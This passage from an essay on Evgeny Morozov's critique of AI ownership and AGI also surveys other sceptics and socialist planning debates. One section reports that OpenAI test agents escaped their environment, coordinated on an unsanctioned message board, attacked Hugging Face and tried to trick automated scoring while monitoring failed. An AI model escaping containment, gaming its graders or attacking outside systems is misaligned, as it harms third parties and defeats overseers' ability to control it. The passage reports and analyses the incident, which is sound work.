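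The weak point in "capitalism versus humanity" is that governments can race too. The United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other without pressure from shareholders. Lovely allows for this in his geopolitical layer, but if governments can race, public ownership of AI would not by itself remove the danger.

The two dangers are compatible, but they can call for opposite policies. Yudkowsky told Lovely that he would put all AI hardware into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. This might prevent a catastrophe, but whoever controlled the data centres would have extraordinary power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to restricting AI to a few trusted hands for roughly this reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Breaking up the largest companies and publishing their models would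 spread that power, but it would also leave more people able to make a disastrous mistake.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The research group METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and roughly 700 had attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later because its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

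This was uncontrolled AI in the plain sense, although it was nothing like an extinction and looked very little like a robot rebellion. METR and its partner Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some of the problems may have been impossible to solve honestly, and the agents behaved worst when they had such a problem and a great deal of computing time.

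California sued OpenAI in November. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta also refused to "pass off the blame to machines". Morozov could agree with all of this, since a phrase like "robot rebellion" makes it easy to forget that a company decided what to test and how closely to watch.

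Bonta's account of OpenAI's motives is still an allegation, and OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. Even if he is right, commercial pressure might explain why the monitoring was poor, but it doesn't explain why the agents tried to cheat. A public laboratory with the same agents and the same monitoring could have had the same accident. A full explanation has to cover both corporate power and the technical failure.

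The investigation also raises a question about private power. METR and Redwood examined the incident at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July. METR thanked the company for sharing transcripts of the agents' reasoning and called this an excellent precedent. Sharing them was unusually open for an AI company, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI's permission.

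### Is Morozov calling AI autocomplete?

In 2026 *The left is missing out on AI*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, accused left-wing intellectuals of refusing to take AI seriously. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", along with similar lines from The Nation, The New Republic and n+1. These critics argue that language models only predict the next word, so they cannot understand anything and must matter less than their makers claim.

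Transformer compares the objection that AI "only predicts the next word" to an old argument against climate science, which held that carbon dioxide, at only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, is too scarce to warm the planet. Just as that argument leaves out how carbon dioxide molecules absorb heat, the objection leaves out what a system needs to represent about the world to predict words well. Developers also now train models to reason through problems step by step, so next-word prediction may no longer fully describe what the models do.

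The article doesn't mention Morozov, and the charge fits him only in part. He wrote that the performance of services like ChatGPT is "by design, a refusal to grasp reality at a deeper level", which is close to the autocomplete view, and the mathematical proofs of October 2026 count against both. But he doesn't conclude that AI is unimportant. Transformer complains that the critics it quotes treat capitalism as "essentially a fake" system, in which executives sell nonsense to one another until the bubble bursts. Theranos fits that description, but Morozov worried about Uber because passengers found it useful enough to depend on. He also later used AI in his own work.

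Morozov would find it harder to answer Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who says in the article that if he were on the left he would first ask how AI could help government deliver public services. In his 2023 essay, Morozov treats AI in public institutions almost entirely as something private companies sell them for the sake of efficiency. But a welfare office might become stronger if it used AI to process claims faster and kept its staff to handle the difficult ones. That would depend on who controlled the system and what the office did with the time it saved.

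### Four other sceptics

Morozov is one of several writers who think the idea of AGI does harm. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is the closest to his view, and cites his 2013 book in calling AGI a supercharged form of technological solutionism. It adds that earlier solutionists had to show how their product would solve the problem, while promoters of AGI can say that the future system will work it out. For example, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt has dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that AGI has a better chance of solving climate change than people do.

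In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the stronger claim that the term doesn't refer to any definite technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft defined it by whether it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think this vagueness is useful to companies and politicians because it lets them promise future abundance while neglecting their current obligations. They advise asking anyone who invokes AGI which social problems they are "interested in papering over".

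Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, and to spread through important work at a similar pace. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare AI models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all condense what many people know into a form that others can use. A market price, for example, summarises scattered facts about supply and demand. They think it is a mistake to treat AI models as intelligent agents.

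| Account | Is AGI possible? | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morozov | Leaves it open | Public institutions come to depend on private firms and market thinking | Public investment in culture and education |
| AI Now | Doubtful on current methods | The promise of AGI wins money and power for AI companies | Give workers and the public a say in whether and how to use AI |
| Hanna and Bender | The term is too vague to mean anything | Leaders escape accountability and abandon social commitments | Reject the term and ask what it hides |
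| Narayanan and Kapoor | Perhaps, but with no sudden turning point | Misuse, accidents, inequality and concentrated power | Make society resilient, without confining AI to a few firms |
| Farrell and colleagues | The wrong way to think about AI models | AI changes who controls culture and information | Build new norms and institutions, as people did for print |

The accounts differ mainly in how much they depend on limits to AI. AI Now cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also says that, according to Farrell and Bender, large models cannot create and can only reflect and remix what people have already made. The proofs of October 2026 settled questions that no human had settled, so it is no longer safe to rely on that claim. Farrell and his co-authors could drop it and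 still argue that AI, like markets, needs institutions around it.

News of this kind does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because they expect a long delay between a discovery and its effects. The rapid spread of AI tools through federal agencies is an early test of that view, but employees with access to ChatGPT may still work in much the same way. If offices reorganised their work around AI in two or three years, that would be strong evidence against the comparison with electricity.

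Most of Morozov's argument would still hold if AGI arrived, because it concerns who owns the technology and who depends on it. The exception is his claim about civic purpose, which assumes a limit to what AI can do. His argument is also harder to refute than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which is not entirely a strength. Even if AI reached a given level of ability by a given date, that would not show him to be wrong, and only the conduct of companies and public bodies could.

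### Analysing inevitability

All these writers dispute that AGI is inevitable, and researchers have begun to study how people come to believe it is. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that AI Now draws on, identifies six traps that talk of AGI creates for researchers. Two of them help to explain why the goal seems inevitable. In the "illusion of consensus", people use "AGI" to mean different things, and so appear to agree on a goal that nobody has defined. In the "goal lottery", a goal succeeds because of money, equipment or luck, and its success then looks like proof that it was the right one.

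This improves on Morozov, who attributes the belief to a general ideology and says little about how it spreads among people who never think about Thatcher. But the argument is supported by examples, not by a count of the researchers who chose their work because of either trap.

Lovely cites a counterexample to inevitability from Myers West, who notes that facial recognition looked unstoppable in 2018 but has since been banned in many places. Those bans stopped particular governments from using the technology, but companies elsewhere kept developing it. A city can refuse to use a technology even if it can't stop others from inventing it, and Morozov's argument about public institutions is mostly about use.

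## What does Morozov want instead, and how has his view changed?

In May 2023 Politico published a proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Morozov objected in his essay that the proposal took AGI for granted. He thought a government that wanted to increase human intelligence would do far better with a Manhattan Project for culture, education and the institutions that nurture them.

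He names only scholarships and public libraries as things the money would buy. He doesn't say how much the project would cost, who would choose between funding a library and a theatre, or how anyone would know whether it had worked. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't help much, because that project had one goal, and a single explosion could show whether the scientists had reached it. The two proposals also conflict only over funding. A country with excellent libraries would still have companies trying to build AGI, and people would still need to make it safe.

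The essay also doesn't discuss how these institutions might use AI themselves. Morozov treats them only as potential victims of AI companies, which could reduce their collections to "mere training data sets". About a year and a half later, he took up the question of whether a library might want AI of its own.

### The AI We Deserve

Boston Review published Morozov's essay "The AI We Deserve" with eight responses in December 2024. In it, he rejects two common positions on AI. Those he calls "realists" accept the industry roughly as it is and seek improvements such as cheaper or more transparent models. The "refuseniks" think AI's military and corporate origins have permanently tainted it. He thinks both groups wrongly assume that AI could not have developed differently.

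Morozov blames the narrowness of existing AI on the "Efficiency Lobby", his name for the military, corporate and bureaucratic interests that have steered the field since the Cold War. They wanted machines that would carry out a given task as well as possible. Philosophers call this way of thinking instrumental reason, which means reasoning only about how to reach a fixed goal.

Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, an American engineer and novelist. Storm contrasted design, in which people decide what they want and shape materials to fit, with eolithism, named after eoliths, chipped stones that archaeologists once took for the earliest tools. People picked up such a stone, instead of making one, because it already more or less suited a purpose and was, in Storm's words, "strongly suggestive of the end in view". Someone designing a doorstop starts by measuring the gap under the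 door, while an eolithist trips over an old flat iron and realises it would hold the door open.

Morozov calls the wider ability ecological reason, which means noticing what one's surroundings offer and letting one's aims change in response. Different people see different things in the same stone because they have different lives. For the same reason, he thinks giving a computer a Rorschach test would be futile. A person's answer to an inkblot is interesting only because of the hopes and anxieties behind it.

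Morozov's own example is a language-learning app. He had ChatGPT write the code, and the app made sixty stories in six languages in fifteen minutes. He takes this as evidence that people can use generative AI to pursue their own curiosity in ways no company planned. But one of the services the app relied on cost $99 a month, which he calls a hefty entrance fee, though he accepts that such services are expensive to run. So the technology can already do what he wants, but private companies decide who may use it and on what terms.

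The example is better evidence for the promise than for the complaint about ownership. A public service would also have computing bills, which its users or taxpayers would have to pay. The more serious problem with private ownership is that a company can change or withdraw a model without asking the people who have built something on it. The app also makes efficiency look better than Morozov's argument does. A human writer might need weeks to produce sixty stories, while Morozov was free to play with the idea because he lost almost nothing when a story was dull.

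In one response, *AI's Walking Dog*, the musician Brian Eno agreed with Morozov about ownership but had enjoyed AI less. He had tried several programs that write songs and make pictures, but they quickly became tedious because he learned almost nothing from using them. He wrote that it was "like getting the postcard instead of the holiday". The difference may be that Morozov still had to read his stories and learn the languages, while the programs Eno tried did the part of the work that Eno enjoys.

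### Chile, Argentina and the objections

Morozov finds his precedents in Latin America. In Chile in the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government nationalised many factories, and its Cybersyn project linked them to the capital by telex so that officials could spot problems quickly. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the network to direct the trucks that were still running. The Argentine mathematician Oscar Varsavsky built computer models of whole societies to work out what a country would need if it chose aims other than the fastest possible growth.

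The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn along with Allende's government. Morozov concludes that a better idea of technology achieves little without "a radical political project" behind it. Cybersyn and Varsavsky's work are evidence that public bodies can use computers for ends a market would not choose, but they have little to do with eolithism. Cybersyn helped officials manage production, and Varsavsky started from explicit aims.

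Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked what the radical project would be today. He thought this mattered more than where AI might have gone in another history, and warned that control by the governments we have might be no better than control by companies. He also thought Morozov's contrast between efficiency and play left out care, since a playful machine would care no more than an efficient one. A clerk who understands your concern but has to follow the rules is maddening because his sympathy can't change the outcome.

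In his reply, Morozov said that care was central to his idea, since what people notice depends on what matters to them. He wanted a "non-AI project" rather than more playful AI. It would use some of the same technologies, along with other social and cultural resources, to develop people's moral reasoning, political imagination and appreciation of art. This is recognisably his 2023 programme with a place for technology added. He granted that Winograd's question about politics was hard, and answered it only in outline. He said the project would resemble the Latin American ones and look for noncapitalist paths of development, which would differ between the United States and Kenya.

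Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and the public interest, defended problem solving. They pointed out that Morozov had used AI with an explicit goal, learning languages. Morozov replied that ecological reason had never excluded goals, because even someone who picks up stones by chance has long-term projects that make certain stones look useful. This accounts for the example, but it also makes the two kinds of reason harder to tell apart, because good engineers constantly revise their aims when they see what their materials can do.

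The respondents also disagreed about public investment. Schneier and Sanders want governments and civil society to build AI as basic infrastructure, and cite BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration released in 2022, and SEA-LION, which Singapore's government built for Southeast Asian languages. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute are warier. They argue that companies already decide what counts as progress in AI, so public programmes tend to follow the companies' lead and benefit them. One of their examples is the call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", which suggests that Morozov's opponents could easily use his slogan for their own ends.

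The journalist Brian Merchant provided the kind of practical example that Morozov's essay needed. In 2023, striking Hollywood screenwriters refused to let studios generate scripts with AI, and won a three-year contract that let them decide how to use AI in their own work. They acted like refuseniks and gained some control over the technology, so who has the power to refuse may matter more than the division between realists and refuseniks.

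### Socialism after AI

In December 2025 Morozov published *Socialism After AI* in The Ideas Letter, a magazine of the Open Society Foundations. The essay criticizes socialists, who might be expected to agree with him, for treating technology as a neutral tool. He argues that they assume a better-run society could take over the machines capitalism has built and use them for better goals.

He mainly criticizes Aaron Benanav, a scholar of global development at Cornell, who had published a detailed design for a socialist economy earlier that year. In Benanav's design, people would buy things with credits they could not trade, and firms would use a separate currency of points. Firms could not keep their surplus points to invest. Instead, Investment Boards would choose which large projects to fund, weighing efficiency against ecology, care, free time and the quality of work. The boards would consist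 of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. A public database called the Data Matrix would show the likely costs of each choice.

Morozov objects that people form their values partly by using a technology. Suppose a board wants AI in schools to support learning and prevent cheating. After two years of working with chatbots, teachers may have changed their minds about what an essay is for, or which kinds of help count as cheating. The board would then be judging AI by standards that were changing through its use. "Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life", he writes, and people are working out what it means for teaching or friendship as they go along.

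Morozov therefore wants cities, cooperatives and political movements to run many experiments. A city might maintain open models trained on public documents and local knowledge, and use them in schools, clinics and housing offices under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People would use these systems for a while, then change or abandon them. He would judge each one by whether it helped people do and understand more.

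He calls the result "socialist baroque", adapting a term from the philosopher Bolívar Echeverría, for whom a baroque attitude meant accepting that modern life is here to stay while refusing to live it in the way that suits capital. A year earlier, in his reply to the Boston Review respondents, Morozov had complained about "endlessly qualifying AI with adjectives", listing "socialist" among them. He now wrote of "a socialist AI society" and of AI systems under collective control, which is much closer to the public AI that Schneier and Sanders had proposed.

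### Who would pay for the experiments?

Benanav answered in early 2026 with *A Real Political Economy of Technology*. He agrees that people's values change as they act, but says this is as true of having a child or moving to another country as it is of using AI. Railways and electricity also spread before anyone knew exactly what they were for. His boards would choose between rival projects, see what happened, and revise their priorities, rather than begin with a fixed list of values.

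He then asks who would pay. In his system a school could try existing AI tools without asking any board. But suppose a district wanted its own system, which would cost 20 to 30 million points including the hardware and staff to run it, and the whole education sector had 100 million to invest that year. The sector could fund five such systems at most, and that would leave nothing for other investments. Morozov wants experiments "at scale, with real resources" but doesn't say who would choose among them.

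This is a good objection. If values change through use, no board can permanently settle the standards for school AI, but it can still decide what to fund this year and reconsider next year. Benanav's claim that AI agents "remain undelivered" is weaker. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But his argument about scarcity doesn't depend on that claim, and more useful AI would probably increase the competition for electricity and money.

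Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, criticised both men in *Automate the C-Suite*. He found Morozov's collectively governed AI suspiciously similar to Benanav's boards, except that it was "generated from below". He also pointed out that AI companies already run the sort of open-ended experiment Morozov admires. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude managed a real vending machine. It ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation as marketing and failed to make a profit. A second model, brought in as its chief executive, helped little.

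Weatherby takes the experiment more seriously than its results seem to deserve. He argues that AI grew out of the same mathematics of optimal decisions as modern economics, so its logical end point is to replace people who make decisions for a living, starting with executives. He doesn't propose this as a policy or expect it to happen. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replied that he would believe it when an AI system persuaded the rulers of Saudi Arabia to write a billion-dollar cheque. He thinks the important part of a chief executive's job is selling a story, and managing is the least of it.

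That doesn't answer Weatherby's point about experiments. If Anthropic and a city council can both put an AI in charge of a shop to see what happens, experimenting can't be what makes the council's version socialist. The difference must be who owns the system, who is allowed to stop it and what happens to the proceeds, which are the institutional questions Benanav was asking.

Morozov replied mostly that Benanav had misread him. He was right on one point, since his first essay says plainly that values are not fixed in Benanav's system. His complaint was about alienation, the feeling that even admirable values have come down from a distant committee. He also argued that Benanav's design still runs on efficiency, because its firms must stay within budgets and account for everything they do. Such a firm can pursue care efficiently, but Morozov asks what it would mean to pursue it "caringly".

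A nursing home shows what he may have in mind. A manager can count baths and meals and try to provide more of them for the same money, but an hour spent listening to a lonely resident looks like waste in the accounts unless somebody invents a measure for it, and measuring it might spoil it. Even if the category of efficiency were abolished, though, somebody would still have to decide how to divide the home's limited staff hours between residents.

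Morozov declined to say how it should be made. He writes that he once worked on designs for socialist planning, but had decided by 2020 that socialism's problem was not a lack of better machinery. Benanav, he says, "wants blueprints; I've handed him a mood board". Morozov thinks socialists first need to offer a life that people would want, and that most people would sooner go to Mars than sit through meetings about which lights to turn off. He may be right about the meetings, but a city that adopted his own proposal would immediately need a committee to decide its budget.

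### From efficiency to worldmaking

In 2023 Morozov described neoliberalism as a creed of efficiency and adaptation. By 2026 he was calling it a project of "worldmaking" that appeals to people by promising they can experiment, create things and remake themselves. He relies on a 1991 article by the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who wrote that the market economy "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". They defended it as a set of rules under which people can try things out and discover aims they didn't have before. Morozov thinks Silicon Valley has turned this theory into an everyday experience. Someone who describes an idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and watches it become a working program is doing serious work within real limits and feels free doing it.

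This corrects the 2023 essay's account of why people like the market, but not its account of what the market does to institutions. A hospital may still neglect emergency care because elective surgery pays better, even if its patients enjoy using AI at home. Morozov still attacks efficiency as a capitalist category, but he now thinks that defenders of capitalism no longer need to prove it efficient, so showing that it is wasteful or unjust will not be enough to win people over.

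The adaptation bias is harder to fit in, because adjusting to the world seems nearly the opposite of making new worlds. The two can be reconciled if they apply to different things. A commuter in Chicago could build an app to avoid crowded trains while the track stayed as it was. She would have made something new for herself while adapting to everything she shared with other people. Morozov doesn't put it this way, but he does say that the promise of worldmaking is often fraudulent and that its benefits are grotesquely unequal.

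His evidence for the new account is thin. Buchanan and Vanberg's work shows how two economists defended markets, and the speeches of Steve Jobs or Elon Musk show how entrepreneurs like to describe themselves. Neither shows why most people put up with capitalism. They may simply want cheap goods and a steady job. Researchers could survey people who use AI at work to find out whether they value it more for saving time or for letting them do things they couldn't do before, and whether this affects what they think of the companies that make it.

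Morozov's view also changed less than the dates suggest. He may have given up on better planning machinery by 2020, three years before the *New York Times* essay. That essay was short and written for a general audience, and the three biases it described were perhaps the simplest version of a larger view.

Morozov now gives the state a bigger role. In *Socialism After AI*, he argues that Google's rise was inseparable from "American control over communications infrastructure" and from a security order that sent the world's internet traffic through the United States. In the 2023 essay, he mostly presented companies as taking over work from the state. His later account allows for a government that builds up its technology companies for its own purposes, so it better answers the objection that the US government in 2026 hardly looked neoliberal.

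Morozov still believes that ownership matters, whether he is writing about Uber's investors, the $99 service or a city's own models. He also still rejects the idea that things had to turn out this way. His 2023 essay attacked Thatcher's "there is no alternative", and he attacked the phrase again at the end of his reply in Boston Review. According to the publisher's summary of a later essay, Morozov (2026) blames the technology companies' power on "failure of will" and says that people have forgotten how to build institutions that serve the public.

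His next book, *Freedom as a Service*, is due in February 2027. According to the publisher's description, he returns to solutionism and describes an "organic capitalism" that cheerfully admits its failures and then sells remedies for them. He proposes "obsoletism" instead, which means changing the world so that a problem no longer arises. The 2023 essay describes a town with nowhere to walk. Obsoletism there would presumably mean building paths and parks, so that nobody needed an app to get them moving. The paths would compete with the schools for money, which is the problem Benanav wanted Morozov to address.
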